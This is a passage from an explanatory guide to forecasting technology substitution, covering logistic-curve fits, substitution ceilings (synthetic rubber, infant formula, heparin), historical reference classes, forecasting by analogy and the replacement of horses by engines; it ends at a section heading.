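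Neither model allows for a second challenger. In Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka's model for several competitors, each technology's share next year is its current share multiplied by its competitiveness and divided by the average competitiveness. Suppose an incumbent has 90% of the job, a substitute 9% and a newer substitute 1%, with competitiveness of 1, 1.2 and 1.5 respectively. The older substitute's share peaks at about 27% after ten or eleven years and falls to 9% by year twenty, when a forecast that ignored the newer substitute would have put it at 79%.

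A model of this kind is worth the extra work when a newer rival already has a measurable share, or when the substitute is displacing several incumbents at different speeds. Mercure argues that the speed of a transition depends on both the new technology and the old one, through how fast the new industry can expand and how soon the old equipment wears out. A *k* measured against one incumbent may therefore be wrong for another.

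The competitiveness figures also go out of date. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka found them fairly stable for long periods for the world's energy sources, but in American steelmaking, research changed them so much that earlier trends reversed.

### Signs of a bad fit

A high *R*², the usual measure of how closely a line follows the data, is only weak evidence that a forecast is reliable. Griliches found values of at least 0.89 in every state but told readers to take them "with a grain of salt", because he had left out the extreme readings and measured the fit on the straightened data. Any of the following is a reason to shorten the forecast or widen the range of ceilings.

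- The estimated midpoint is always just ahead, and moves later whenever new data arrive.
- The fitted ceiling is about twice the latest share, or climbs with each new reading.
- Leaving out one or two readings changes the ceiling a lot.
- The points on the straight-line plot bend instead of scattering around the line. If they bend downwards, the true ceiling is probably lower than the assumed one, and if they bend upwards, it is probably higher.
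- Another S-shaped curve fits the past equally well but gives a different date. The Gompertz curve, for instance, starts to slow at 37% of its ceiling instead of 50%.
- The data combine places that started at different times, or a newer technology is taking share from both the substitute and the incumbent.

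## Where replacement stops or reverses

Synthetic rubber took two thirds of the world market within about thirty years of its wartime expansion, but has since lost a good part of that share. A forecaster who extended the curve in the early 1970s would have missed the reversal. A better method would have been to consider each use of rubber separately and ask where natural rubber has a property that synthetics lack, although forecasters who did this have made mistakes too.

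### The rise and fall of synthetic rubber's share

Before the Second World War, synthetics made up 2% of world rubber consumption, according to the World Bank's *An Econometric Model of The World Rubber Economy*. Japan's entry into the war then cut the United States off from the plantations of South-East Asia, and the US government paid for a large synthetic industry. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) puts output at more than 830,000 tonnes a year by 1945. In the early 1950s, Time reported that government-owned plants had made nearly two thirds of the rubber the United States used in the previous year, but by the middle of the decade synthetic rubber's share had fallen to about half.

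The table below gives the world share. The figures for the early 1950s and early 1970s are from the World Bank, and the one for 1961–63 is from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. The 1977 figure is from Fortune's *Natural rubber has a future after all*, and the 2000 figure is from the FAO, the UN's food agency. The last figure is an estimate by the International Rubber Study Group, reported in the European Rubber Journal's *IRSG expects significant growth in rubber demand to 2032* (2026). The right-hand column gives the values of a Fisher–Pry line through the shares for 1951–53 and 1971–73.

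| Period | Synthetic share | Fisher–Pry line |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–53 | 43% | 43% |
| 1961–63 | 55% | 55% |
| 1971–73 | 67% | 67% |
| 1977 | 67% | 73% |
| 2000 | 60% | 90% |
| 2025 | 52% | 97% |

The line fits the early 1960s almost exactly, so a forecaster in 1973 had good reason to trust it. Smith (1972), who worked on tyre compounds at Dunlop, had already reached a similar result by assuming constant growth of 3.8% a year for natural rubber and 9.7% for synthetic, which is mathematically equivalent to the Fisher–Pry model. He expected synthetics to reach a share of about 75% by 1980.

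In Smith's own figures, the synthetic share rose by more than two percentage points a year in the early 1960s but by only about one point a year later in the decade. A logistic curve with a 100% ceiling is nearly straight around its midpoint, so the slowdown was a warning that the share might level off below 100%. His tonnages give shares of 46.9% in 1960, 55.9% in 1965 and 60.7% in 1970, and a logistic curve through those three points has a ceiling of about 65%. If the last share were one point higher, the ceiling would be 68%. The fitted ceiling is a decent estimate of where the rise stopped, but no logistic curve could have shown the later fall.

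### Going through the uses

Rubber heats up when it flexes because it does not return all the energy used to bend it. In a thick tyre under a heavy load, the heat escapes slowly and can destroy the tyre. Smith noted that styrene-butadiene rubber, the main synthetic, costs less than natural rubber and resists abrasion better, but is less resilient and builds up more heat. Makers of tyres for aircraft, giant trucks and off-road vehicles therefore preferred natural rubber.

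Some people expected synthetics to take over even these uses. In *The Influence of Price Factors in the Competition Between Natural and Synthetic*, Meegama called heavy truck and aircraft tyres natural rubber's "last bastion" and thought synthetics had already entered that market. A January 1974 newspaper item, *Tyre predictions*, reported that tyre company engineers expected car tyres would soon be made entirely from synthetic materials.

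But tyre design was moving toward radials, which need more natural rubber than the older cross-ply tyres. In a radial tyre the cords run straight across from one edge to the other, whereas in a cross-ply tyre they cross at an angle. Radials were spreading in Western Europe in the 1960s and came into large-scale use in North America and Japan in the early 1970s. Smith gave the synthetic content of each type, so a forecaster could have estimated the effect of the change.

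| Use | Part of all rubber | Synthetic content, cross-ply | Synthetic content, radial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car tyres | 25% | 80% | 60% |
| Large truck tyres | 25% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Everything else | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| All rubber | 100% | 66% | 59% |

Tyres used about half of all rubber, but the even split between cars and trucks and the 80% for everything else are assumptions. Under these assumptions, the ceiling falls from 66% to 59% when radials replace cross-ply tyres, even though the rubbers themselves don't change.

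The 59% is very close to the FAO's figure for 2000, but partly by luck. The FAO put the synthetic content at about 50% in tyres and 71% in other goods, so the estimate was too low for tyres and too high for the rest. Weighting by volume lets forecasters find errors like these by checking each part of the estimate separately.

Smith's percentages reflected prices as well as chemistry. Synthetic polyisoprene is nearly the same material as natural rubber, and he thought the best grades could replace natural rubber directly. But those grades were expensive, possibly because the very pure raw material they required was scarce. If polyisoprene had become cheap, the ceiling could have been much closer to 100%.

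### Prices, planting and politics

The price of crude oil, the raw material for most synthetic rubber, quadrupled in 1973–74. In the World Bank's model, if natural rubber becomes 10% cheaper relative to synthetic, its market share rises by only about 1.4% in the short term, because manufacturers change their recipes gradually. In the long term it rises by about 12%, for example from 33% to 37%.

The synthetic share also depends on how many trees farmers have planted. A rubber tree takes about six years to start producing, so growers cannot respond quickly to a shortage. A UNIDO forecast therefore assumed that makers of synthetic rubber would build enough capacity to fill the gap between total demand and the natural supply. On that assumption, better yields or more planting lower the synthetic share even if buyers' preferences stay the same.

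The FAO underestimated this effect. In the early 2000s it went through the uses of rubber and forecast that natural rubber's share would fall from 40% to 36% by 2010, partly because it expected a shortage, with output growing by 1.3% a year. Output has since grown by about 3% a year, to some 15 million tonnes, eight times its mid-1950s level, and natural rubber's share has risen to 48%. Macplas' *A market in pause* reports that in 2025 natural rubber consumption rose slightly while synthetic consumption fell.

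Some of natural rubber's recovery had little to do with either material. The Soviet Union used huge amounts of rubber, less than 10% of it natural. After its collapse, world consumption of natural rubber grew by 32% over the 1990s while that of synthetic rubber grew by 4%, and the FAO considered the collapse the main reason. In Brazil, policy raised synthetic rubber's share instead. According to Smith, Brazil imported very little Malaysian rubber, and Brazilian natural rubber was worse and cost twice as much. Synthetic rubber cost about a third as much as Brazilian natural rubber, so manufacturers used as much synthetic as they could.

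### Infant formula

Rubber's reversal was gradual, but American mothers returned to breastfeeding within a decade. The Institute of Medicine's *Nutrition During Lactation* (1991) describes an unprecedented rise in formula feeding in the early twentieth century. Its national figures start with babies born in 1936–40. Many of the later figures come from a postal survey by Ross Laboratories, a formula maker. KellyMom, a breastfeeding website, compiled the survey's results up to 2003. In US government surveys, which use a different sample, about 83% of children born in 2019 had been breastfed.

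| Year of birth | Babies breastfed at the start |
|---|---|
| 1936–40 | 77% |
| 1970 | About 25% |
| 1972 | 22% |
| 1982 | About 61% |
| 1990 | 52% |
| 2002 | 70% |
| 2003 | 66% |
| 2019 | About 83% |

These figures count a baby as breastfed even if it also gets formula. In 2001, 30% of babies got no breast milk in hospital, but 54% were not exclusively breastfed there, and by six months 83% were not. Formula's share therefore depends heavily on what is counted, and most American babies still drink some formula.

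Formula first spread among wealthy women who followed the latest ideas, at a time when people increasingly valued anything scientific. Less educated women adopted it later. In the 1970s educated women were again the first to change when they returned to breastfeeding. They again cited science, including evidence on immunity and on bonding between mother and baby, and many had also become interested in natural childbirth. Breastfeeding rates among low-income women hardly changed at first.

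Professional advice may have strengthened the first recovery in breastfeeding but did not start it, since the American Academy of Pediatrics strongly urged breastfeeding in the late 1970s, several years after the low. Marketing rules and family leave cannot explain the recovery, because the share of babies breastfed had almost tripled by 1982. The World Health Assembly adopted a code restricting the marketing of formula in 1981, but the United States voted against it, and no federal law guaranteed even unpaid family leave until 1993.

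Leave from work may affect how long mothers breastfeed more than whether they start. In a 1987 survey, 54.5% of mothers started breastfeeding, whether or not they had a full-time job six months later. By then, 10% of the employed mothers were still breastfeeding, compared with 24% of those not working. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so work may not explain the whole gap.

The later growth in breastfeeding occurred among different women. Newswise (1997) reported that breastfeeding at six months nearly doubled between 1989 and 1995 among the groups least likely to do it, including mothers in WIC, a federal food programme for low-income families.

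### Could a curve have shown the turn?

A logistic curve through the figures for 1936–40 and 1970 gives 12% of babies breastfed in 1982 and 3% in 2001. The actual figures were about 61% and 70%. Changing the ceiling would not have corrected the forecast, because a logistic curve rising towards its ceiling never falls. The Bass model has the same limitation.

In the 1950s, women with a high school education breastfed less than women with either more or less schooling. By 1970, the more schooling women had, the more likely they were to breastfeed. The most educated women, whose predecessors had taken up formula first, were now the least likely to use it, which should have made a forecaster doubt that other women would keep moving towards formula. This pattern would not have shown when the trend would reverse, and researchers published some of the best national data on these differences only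 around 1980.

The return to breastfeeding was also easy in practice because nearly every mother could still produce milk, even while formula was popular. A return to natural dyes, by contrast, would have required farmers to replant whole regions.

Extending the upward trend would have been wrong too. The breastfeeding rate fell again in the 1980s, from about 61% to 52%, before recovering. Ross changed its sample weighting during this period, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the Institute of Medicine thought the decline was real.

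### Heparin

Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has no substitution curve to fit because manufacturers still extract almost all of it from the intestines of slaughtered pigs. Hospitals have good reasons to want another source. Contaminated heparin from China was linked to dozens of deaths in the United States in 2007 and 2008, and an epidemic among pigs can reduce the supply. The raw material is fairly cheap because it is a by-product of pork, but farmers won't raise more pigs just to meet demand for heparin.

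Heparin is also much harder to make than insulin. Insulin is a protein, so a microbe can build it from a gene. Heparin is a mixture of sugar chains of different lengths, and several enzymes attach sulphate groups to them in varying patterns.

Chemists can make the five-sugar segment of heparin that triggers its main effect on clotting. It has been sold as fondaparinux since the early 2000s, but its synthesis takes about fifty steps. If these were done in sequence and each kept 90% of the material, only 0.5% would remain. Chemists lose less by making several pieces separately and then joining them. Fondaparinux also reproduces only some of heparin's effects. The usual antidote to heparin doesn't reverse fondaparinux, so surgeons who must restore clotting quickly after a heart operation still need heparin from animals.

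A more promising route uses bacteria to make a plain sugar chain, then enzymes to modify it. Researchers have made heparin-like material this way in the laboratory, but world demand for heparin is on the order of 100 tonnes a year. To replace pigs as the source, a producer would need cheap enzymes, a cheap supply of the compound that donates the sulphate groups, and close control over chain length and sulphate pattern in every batch. Regulators would also need evidence that the product works as safely as heparin from pigs.

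The eventual ceiling could still be very high. Hospitals have no particular preference for pig products, and some patients object to them on religious grounds. Low use today is therefore weak evidence of a low ceiling, and the main uncertainty is when a producer can meet the technical and cost conditions.

### A checklist for the ceiling

The forecaster can put these questions to each use separately, then add up the uses by volume.

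1. *Would buyers switch if the substitute were free?* If so, the ceiling is economic. Changes in feedstock prices, the incumbent's yields or the amount farmers plant can move it. Synthetic polyisoprene faced this kind of ceiling.
2. *If not, would they switch to a free version that matched the incumbent's performance?* If so, the ceiling is technical. A better substitute can raise it, and a change in the job can lower it, as radial tyres did.
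3. *If they would still refuse, who or what is stopping them?* The ceiling then comes from preference or policy. New evidence, professional advice, import rules or the habits of an influential group can move it quickly in either direction.
4. *Could the incumbent expand again?* If mothers can still produce milk or growers can plant more trees, the forecast needs a separate probability that the share will fall after it has peaked.
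5. *Which of these answers could change before the forecast date?* For each one that could, the forecaster should work out a second ceiling and give it a probability.

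## Choosing historical comparisons

A substitute that nobody has sold yet has no sales data to extrapolate, so forecasters usually compare it with past replacements. An optimist about a new milk protein may cite madder, a dye crop that growers largely gave up within about ten years of the first synthetic alizarin. A sceptic may point out that Americans kept eating more butter than margarine for almost ninety years after margarine was invented. Forecasters who can choose any comparison can defend almost any date. Using a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, makes that harder.

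### Building the class

The forecaster writes the selection rule before looking up any outcomes. For materials and foods, the rule might include every manufactured product that a company sold before 1975 as a substitute for something then obtained by farming, gathering or slaughter. Because this rule does not require success, it also includes products that stalled or disappeared. Old trade journals and government reports on threatened crops are good sources for these failures, because their writers did not yet know which products would succeed. *Forecasting new products* (2014), a guide from the software company SAS, lists using only past successes among the "worst practices" in forecasting by analogy.

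Every case needs the same entries: the years of first demonstration and first sale, the years in which the product's share of the job reached 10% and 50%, and its highest and latest shares. Leaving a missing entry blank is better than dropping the case, because failures tend to have the poorest records.

Takeover time is a poor measure for comparing successes with failures, because a product that stalls after taking over 6% of the job may have reached that share quickly. The number of years from a technology's first demonstration until it does half the job is more useful, because failures can be included as "never".

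The twelve cases below fit the rule, but a full search would find many more, and most of those would probably be failures. Figures with a question mark are weak because they either are rough reconstructions from scattered records or depend heavily on a definition.

| Substitution | Feasible | Takeover time, years | Ceiling | Years to half the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic alizarin for madder, world | 1868 | 10? | Nearly 100% | 7? |
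| Detergent for soap, US | 1933? | Under 10 to 19 | Over 80% | 22? |
| Synthetic for plant indigo, world | 1880 | 15? | Nearly 100% | 25? |
| Synthetic for natural fibres, US | 1935 | 25 to nearly 60 | Two thirds? | 35? |
| Synthetic for tree camphor, world | 1903 | Unknown | Most of the market? | 37? |
| Citric acid from mould instead of lemons, world | 1893 | 15? | Nearly 100% | 37? |
| Synthetic for natural rubber, world | 1909 | 58? | 67%, later 52% | 49 |
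| Industrial nitrogen for manure, world | 1909 | 50? | 80%? | 56? |
| Margarine for butter, US | 1869 | 47 to 58 | 70%?, later much lower | 88 |
| Artificial sweeteners for sugar, US | 1879 | Unknown | 6% in 1965 | Never |
| Urea for oilseed meal in animal feed, US | 1930s? | Unknown | 12% in 1964 | Never |
| Corfam for shoe leather, US | 1963? | None | Withdrawn in 1971 | Never |

### The cases behind the figures

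Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès invented margarine in 1869, and *Edible Fats and Oils* (Simmons and Mitchell, 1911) dates its introduction to 1872. It won a prize from Napoleon III but never caught on in France, according to Hagley, an American museum and library of business history. Early margarine contained beef fat, so producing it still required cattle. Hagley also reports that by 1902 the dairy lobby had persuaded most American states to effectively ban manufacturers from dyeing margarine yellow, and that most states did not allow dyed margarine until the 1950s. Families had to mix in the colour at home, and one man who remembered this told the Science History Institute that white margarine was "super unappetizing". Americans began eating more margarine than butter in the late 1950s. Margarine's share peaked at roughly 70%, and butter overtook it again in the 2000s.

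The takeover time for fibres depends mostly on how the forecaster classifies rayon, which is made from wood pulp. A Du Pont study reported in *Synthetic Fibre Consumption* found that American use of man-made fibres, evidently including rayon, grew by nearly 400% between 1937 and 1951. Its tonnages imply that their share rose from about 5% to 20%, which gives a takeover time of 42 years if the ceiling is 100%. USDA's *Synthetic Substitutes in Agricultural Markets* (1967) grouped rayon with cotton and wool. By that count, the share of synthetics rose from 2.8% in 1949 to 32.8% in 1965, even though they cost more than cotton, and the takeover time is 25 years.

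Detergents worked better in hard water, where soap leaves a scum, and a household could switch by buying a different box. Tiki-Toki's *History of Laundry Products*, a user-made timeline, dates the first synthetic laundry detergent to 1933. Soap producers' figures, reported by Time, show detergents rising from about 10% to 44% of American output in five post-war years, which implies a takeover time of 11 years. USDA figures, which measure raw materials instead of finished products, imply 19 years. Many people kept using soap to wash their skin.

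How far synthetic nitrogen fertiliser can replace natural sources depends on the job being replaced. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes urged his colleagues to synthesise fertiliser before natural deposits ran out, as Crawford recounts. Fritz Haber demonstrated his ammonia process in 1909, and BASF opened a factory in 1913. Industrial nitrogen has since replaced nearly all guano and mined nitrate. It supplies perhaps four fifths of the nitrogen that farmers spread as fertiliser or manure, but only about half of what reaches cropland when legumes and other natural sources are included. Manure also improves soil structure. *From Natural to Synthetic?*, from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, reports that citrus growers in Palestine between the wars wanted more manure even as it became scarce and expensive and synthetic fertiliser became cheaper.

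Citric acid for drinks and medicines once came mostly from Italian lemons. Carl Wehmer found in 1893 that moulds could make it, but his attempt at manufacture failed. In 1917 James Currie described a much more productive mould. Pfizer began making citric acid with mould in 1919, and by the early 1930s fermentation supplied most of the world's citric acid. Counting from Currie's work instead of Wehmer's shortens the time to that point from 37 years to 13. Fermentation replaced lemons only as a source of acid, and growers still sell them as fruit.

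Camphor, distilled from the wood of a tree, was an essential ingredient of celluloid, and Japan controlled the supply through its colony in Taiwan. In 1905 the Berlin company Schering developed a synthetic route, which was too expensive at first. Schering later became a serious competitor, but its process started from pine turpentine, and the blockade of Germany in the First World War cut off the right kind of pine. After the war, Schering had to invest heavily to re-establish itself. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science uses this history to argue against simple stories of replacement. The history also makes a takeover time hard to define, because synthetic camphor's market share probably rose, collapsed and rose again.

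### Adding the failures

Among the nine products that got halfway, the median wait was 37 years, and the middle half of the cases ran from 25 to 49 years. Adding the three failures raises the median to 43 years. The spread changes more, because a quarter of the cases never got halfway, so the middle half no longer has an upper limit. The chance of getting halfway within fifty years drops from seven in nine (78%) to seven in twelve (58%).

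Three failures is almost certainly too few. If there were nine, as many as the successes, the chance of replacement within fifty years would be 39%, and the median would exceed margarine's 88 years. The number of failures affects the forecast more than any of the doubtful dates in the table, and it is also the number historians are least likely to have recorded.

Survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, handles unfinished cases by counting each one only for as long as it has been observed. For example, moving the rule's cut-off to 2015 would admit semi-synthetic artemisinin, which is only about twenty years past its first demonstration. Calling it a failure would be premature, and leaving it out would discard the evidence that it had not got halfway in that time. Of the thirteen cases including artemisinin, one got halfway in the first twenty years. Artemisinin has no data beyond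 that point, and six of the eleven others still waiting got halfway by year fifty. The chance of still waiting at fifty years is therefore 12/13 × 5/11, or 42%, so the chance of having got halfway is 58%. Counting artemisinin as a failure would have given 54%.

### Speed given success

Fisher and Pry's seventeen substitutions were all well under way, so they show how long a successful substitution takes but not how likely a substitution is to succeed. Peterka's *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (1977) reprints the list. Nine of the substitutions clearly replaced a natural material, and their median takeover time is 42 years, compared with 23 for the other eight.

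The list includes plastic cars replacing metal ones, with a takeover time of 16 years and a midpoint in 1981. That substitution failed, since most car bodies are still metal, but this could not have been known when the list was compiled.

The 1967 USDA article is a better test because it describes six American markets whose outcomes were then unknown. Synthetics had passed 5% in all six.

| Market | Synthetic share, start | Synthetic share, end | What happened later |
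|---|---|---|---|
| Soap and detergent materials | 3.7% (1945) | 80.7% (1965) | Synthetics kept most of the market, though plant oils regained some |
| Fibres | 2.8% (1949) | 32.8% (1965) | Synthetics took most of the market |
| Glycerin | 10.3% (1945) | 57.2% (1965) | Cheap glycerin from biodiesel plants drove most synthetic glycerin out |
| Ethyl alcohol | 38.7% (1946) | 83.6% (1965) | Fermented maize now supplies nearly all of it |
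| Sweeteners | 3.7% (1958) | 6.2% (1965) | Synthetics remained a minority |
| Protein feed | 8.7% (1955) | 12.2% (1964) | Urea remained a minority |

Only two of the six synthetics won a lasting majority. Six examples picked by one economist are a small sample, but they count against the idea that a substitute will complete its takeover once it has a few per cent of the market. Glycerin is an especially difficult case for forecasters who fit curves, since the article wrongly expected agriculture's share to keep falling.

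### The case for a fast common pattern

The think tank RethinkX argues that replacement is usually much faster than these medians suggest. Libby, writing for RethinkX in *How synthetic industries replaced natural sources and transformed the world*, says an idea can remain a fantasy for centuries, but can move abruptly from a practical demonstration to everyday use. Once a product meets a need well enough and costs significantly less, people switch, usually "within one or two decades". On this view, people in the old industry don't see the change coming because they assume a trade that has lasted for centuries will continue. They also miss that the new product often enlarges the whole market.

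Libby's examples include indigo, madder, flight and rubber. Passenger flights between London and Paris began in 1919, less than sixteen years after the Wright brothers first flew. Synthetic rubber rose from 0.4% of the American market in 1940 to more than 85% of a larger supply shortly after the war.

These examples are all successes, and they measure different things. A first regular air service is similar to a first sale and is weak evidence of how many travellers had switched. The rubber figure covers one country under wartime orders, and Libby notes that natural rubber regained the lead worldwide and held it until 1960. Synthetic indigo took over within two decades of its launch, but more than two decades after its laboratory synthesis.

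The argument is strongest as a claim about what happens after a product becomes both good enough and much cheaper, and alizarin and citric acid fit that claim well. But urea and artificial sweeteners both stalled, even though USDA figures show they were cheaper than the farm products they competed with. RethinkX could fairly reply that they did not meet the need well enough, because only ruminants can use urea and many people dislike the taste of saccharin. But then someone has to judge whether a product is good enough before applying the rule, and that is usually what people disagree about. If every slow case is taken to show that the product was not yet good enough, no slow case can count against the rule.

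### Adoption lags across countries

Economists have built much larger reference classes by treating each technology in each country as a case. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. The lag varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies. It ends when a technology arrives in a country, which may be decades before the technology does half of any job there.

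Later work separates when a technology arrives in a country from how much the country then uses it. On a graph of use over time, late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right and light use shifts it down. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in when they adopted technologies but widened in how much they used them.

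In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) repeated the exercise for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The mean lag was 41 years and the median 36, but a tenth of the lags were 7 years or less and another tenth were 81 or more. Developing economies used the technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

| Technology | Mean lag in years | Use in developing economies, relative to advanced ones |
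|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fibre | 37 | 61% |
| Fertiliser | 48 | 95% |
| Tractor | 65 | 57% |
| Harvester | 35 | 22% |

Harvesters arrived thirteen years sooner than fertiliser but were eventually used far less. Judging overall success by the lag would therefore rank the two in the wrong order. The fertiliser figures are weaker than the tractor figures because they cover only 20 countries, compared with 86.

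Differences between technologies alone account for about 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone for 28%. Choosing comparable technologies therefore matters more to a forecaster than choosing comparable countries. Countries still differ in consistent ways. Another analysis by Comin and Hobijn found that how fast a country adopts technologies depends most on its education, type of government, openness to trade and experience with earlier technologies.

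This larger class has the same bias as the smaller ones. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so their lags also come only from technologies that succeeded. They could use estimates for only 57% of the pairs of country and technology, because the rest were implausible or imprecise. Short records may also explain part of the apparent acceleration. Fourth-generation mobile networks date from 2009 and the data end in 2023, so a country that takes thirty years to adopt them cannot appear in the data yet.

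The shape of the curve also depends on what researchers measure. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the data include how much each adopter uses them. A takeover time based on the number of farms with a tractor is not directly comparable with one based on the share of land that tractors plough.

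### Testing forecasts by analogy

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) tested whether a fixed procedure improves on casual comparison. They asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Some experts simply gave their judgement. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated each case's similarity to the conflict, and matched its outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then used a set method to derive the forecast from those ratings.

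Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, only slightly better than chance, while the structured forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not improve accuracy. These experts were choosing between outcomes, so the result is better evidence for using the procedure to forecast whether a substitute will stall than for using it to forecast the year of replacement.

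Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, studied a problem closer to forecasting timing. They fitted Bass curves to American sales of 23 products launched before 1995, such as camcorders and cordless telephones. They then used the rates of independent buying and imitation from those curves to forecast yearly sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras and smartphones. The table gives the average error as a percentage of a product's mean yearly sales.

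| Source of the two rates | Average error |
|---|---|
| The product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 14% |
| The best single analogy, chosen afterwards | 30% |
| The most similar product | 65% |
| One product chosen at random | 69% |
| Average of the five most similar products | 53% |
| Average of all 23 products | 53% |

One study compared products on thirteen features, including price, portability and how soon owners would replace them. Forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly better than forecasts based on one chosen at random. Averaging several products helped, but using more than five or six added little.

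Errors in a real forecast would probably be larger, because Goodwin and colleagues estimated each new product's eventual market from its actual sales, which no forecaster would have had. They also found that imitation was stronger for the newer products, so forecasts based on older analogies showed sales growing too slowly. A class made up mostly of nineteenth-century dyes and fats could likewise make replacement look too slow, which would partly offset the bias from leaving out failures.

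### Which features should match

Being in the same industry is a weak reason to compare two technologies. Goodwin and colleagues examined 54 products in five groups, from farm machinery to electronics, and found no significant difference in the two rates between the groups. They also gained nothing from matching products, which is a warning about finer comparisons. But they tested matching only on consumer electronics, which have similar buyers and face similar regulation, while biological substitutions vary greatly in both. Four features seem worth matching, mainly because the histories show how each could change the speed of replacement.

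Households could switch from soap to detergent without scrapping any equipment. If buyers must wait for a machine, building or orchard to wear out before adopting a new technology, a forecast based on the switch to detergent will be too early.

Historical cases differ in how many decision-makers were involved. A few beverage and drug manufacturers could shift most of the demand for citric acid, but the adoption of margarine depended on millions of households.

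Laws against colouring margarine lasted half a century. Laws can also block a product completely, as they did with some substitutes in other foods, according to Journey to Forever's *Conditions and Trends of Consumption*, an older study of the fats trade. A case from an unregulated market can still help predict how quickly a regulated product will spread after approval, but not when it will be approved.

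Historical comparisons differ in whether the product is an ingredient or something consumers see. A molecule of citric acid is the same whether it comes from a mould or a lemon, and nobody sees it in a drink. But the trade can be suspicious even of an ingredient. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, BASF avoided the word "artificial" in its early marketing of synthetic indigo and sold it as "pure indigo".

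Of the twelve products in the table, seven were inputs that firms or farmers bought, and their median wait to take over half the job was 37 years. The other five were things that people ate, wore or washed with at home, and their median wait was 88 years. A longer wait for household products is plausible, but with only five cases, the size of the gap means very little. Removing Corfam alone would lower the household median to about 62 years.

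## Horses and engines

Forecasters who argue by analogy cite the horse more than any other case. In 1910 horses and mules did most of the hauling and field work in the United States, and by 1960 engines did nearly all of it. The records are unusually good, and they conflict with some figures now in circulation.

### How fast the horses went

The first column of figures below comes from the farm censuses published by USDA, which include foals and donkeys too. The other two columns come from *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). The last column gives tractors' share of the pulling power available on farms.

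| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.6 million | No figure | No figure |
| 1910 | 24.1 million | No figure | No figure |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 23.1% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 46.9% | 88% |
| 1959 (power: 1960) | 3.0 million | 72.3% | 97% |

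Farmers owned about 246,000 tractors in 1920, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). In 1954 they owned 4.69 million, more than the 4.1 million horses and mules that remained.

Towns had far fewer horses than farms. Roberts's *The Horse* gives the 1900 census figure of 2.9 million non-farm horses, or 13% of the total. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and only 380,000 in 1925. The last figure is doubtful, since *Time* reported in the 1920s that the usual number in cities was 1.8 million. But the cropland used to feed non-farm animals shrank from 14 million acres in 1915 to 2 million in 1930, which fits a collapse in the number of horses.

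In a December 2025 essay, the AI researcher Andy Jones says that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, but the number on farms fell by 60%. Jones's chart shows horses per person, and even that number fell by only about 67% as the human population grew from about 123 million to 151 million. It took from 1920 to 1954 for the number of horses per person to fall by nearly 90%. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the economics of the case, says that the horse population was 70% below its peak in 1950 and 85% below it in 1960. The first figure matches the census, but the second is slightly too low, because the number on farms was already 88% below its peak by 1959.

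The decline on farms was steady, with 6.3 million animals lost in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million in the 1950s. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, described the decline as accelerating, from 44% in the twenty years to 1940 to 46% in the next ten and 57% in the eight after that. Both descriptions are accurate because a steady loss is a growing percentage of a shrinking herd. The number of animals fell by anything like 90% within twenty years only in towns, between 1910 and 1925.

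### Why railways needed horses

Steam locomotives destroyed some horse businesses almost at once. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one did by 1833, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Horses still carried passengers and goods to and from the stations, however, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

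The effect depends on how much of the work the new machine takes and how much trade grows in response. If the machine takes over a fraction *s* of the incumbent's work on each unit of output, the incumbent's total work rises only if output grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *s*). Suppose a wagon used to carry goods 100 miles, and a railway takes over 90 of them. Horses then have more work than before only if traffic grows more than tenfold. If the railway took over 99 miles, traffic would have to grow more than a hundredfold, and if it took over all 100, horses would have no work on the route however much traffic grew.

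Canals are a borderline case. A horse can tow about fifty times as much on water as it can pull in a cart, so traffic along the route had to grow fiftyfold to keep the same number of horses busy. It is hard to say whether traffic grew that much, although the country's total demand for horses held up.

The American figures show the same trend as the English ones. According to a Microsoft article on the horse economy, America had 8.6 million horses in 1870, one for every five people, and 21.2 million by 1900, more than one for every four. But settlers were ploughing up the West in those years, so the English transport figures are better evidence of the effect of railways.

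The combustion engine left horses with hardly any work. Cars and lorries took over the short trips that railways had created, and tractors took over field work. Horses lost the road work first. When only 3.6% of farms had a tractor, more farms had cars than tractors in every state, according to Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South*.

A narrow substitute can raise demand for the incumbent, while a general one ends it. This makes forecasting difficult, because a machine can start out narrow and become general. In a 1915 sales booklet, a tractor maker assured farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs, which fairly described the limits of the tractors then on sale.

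### The timing of the tractor

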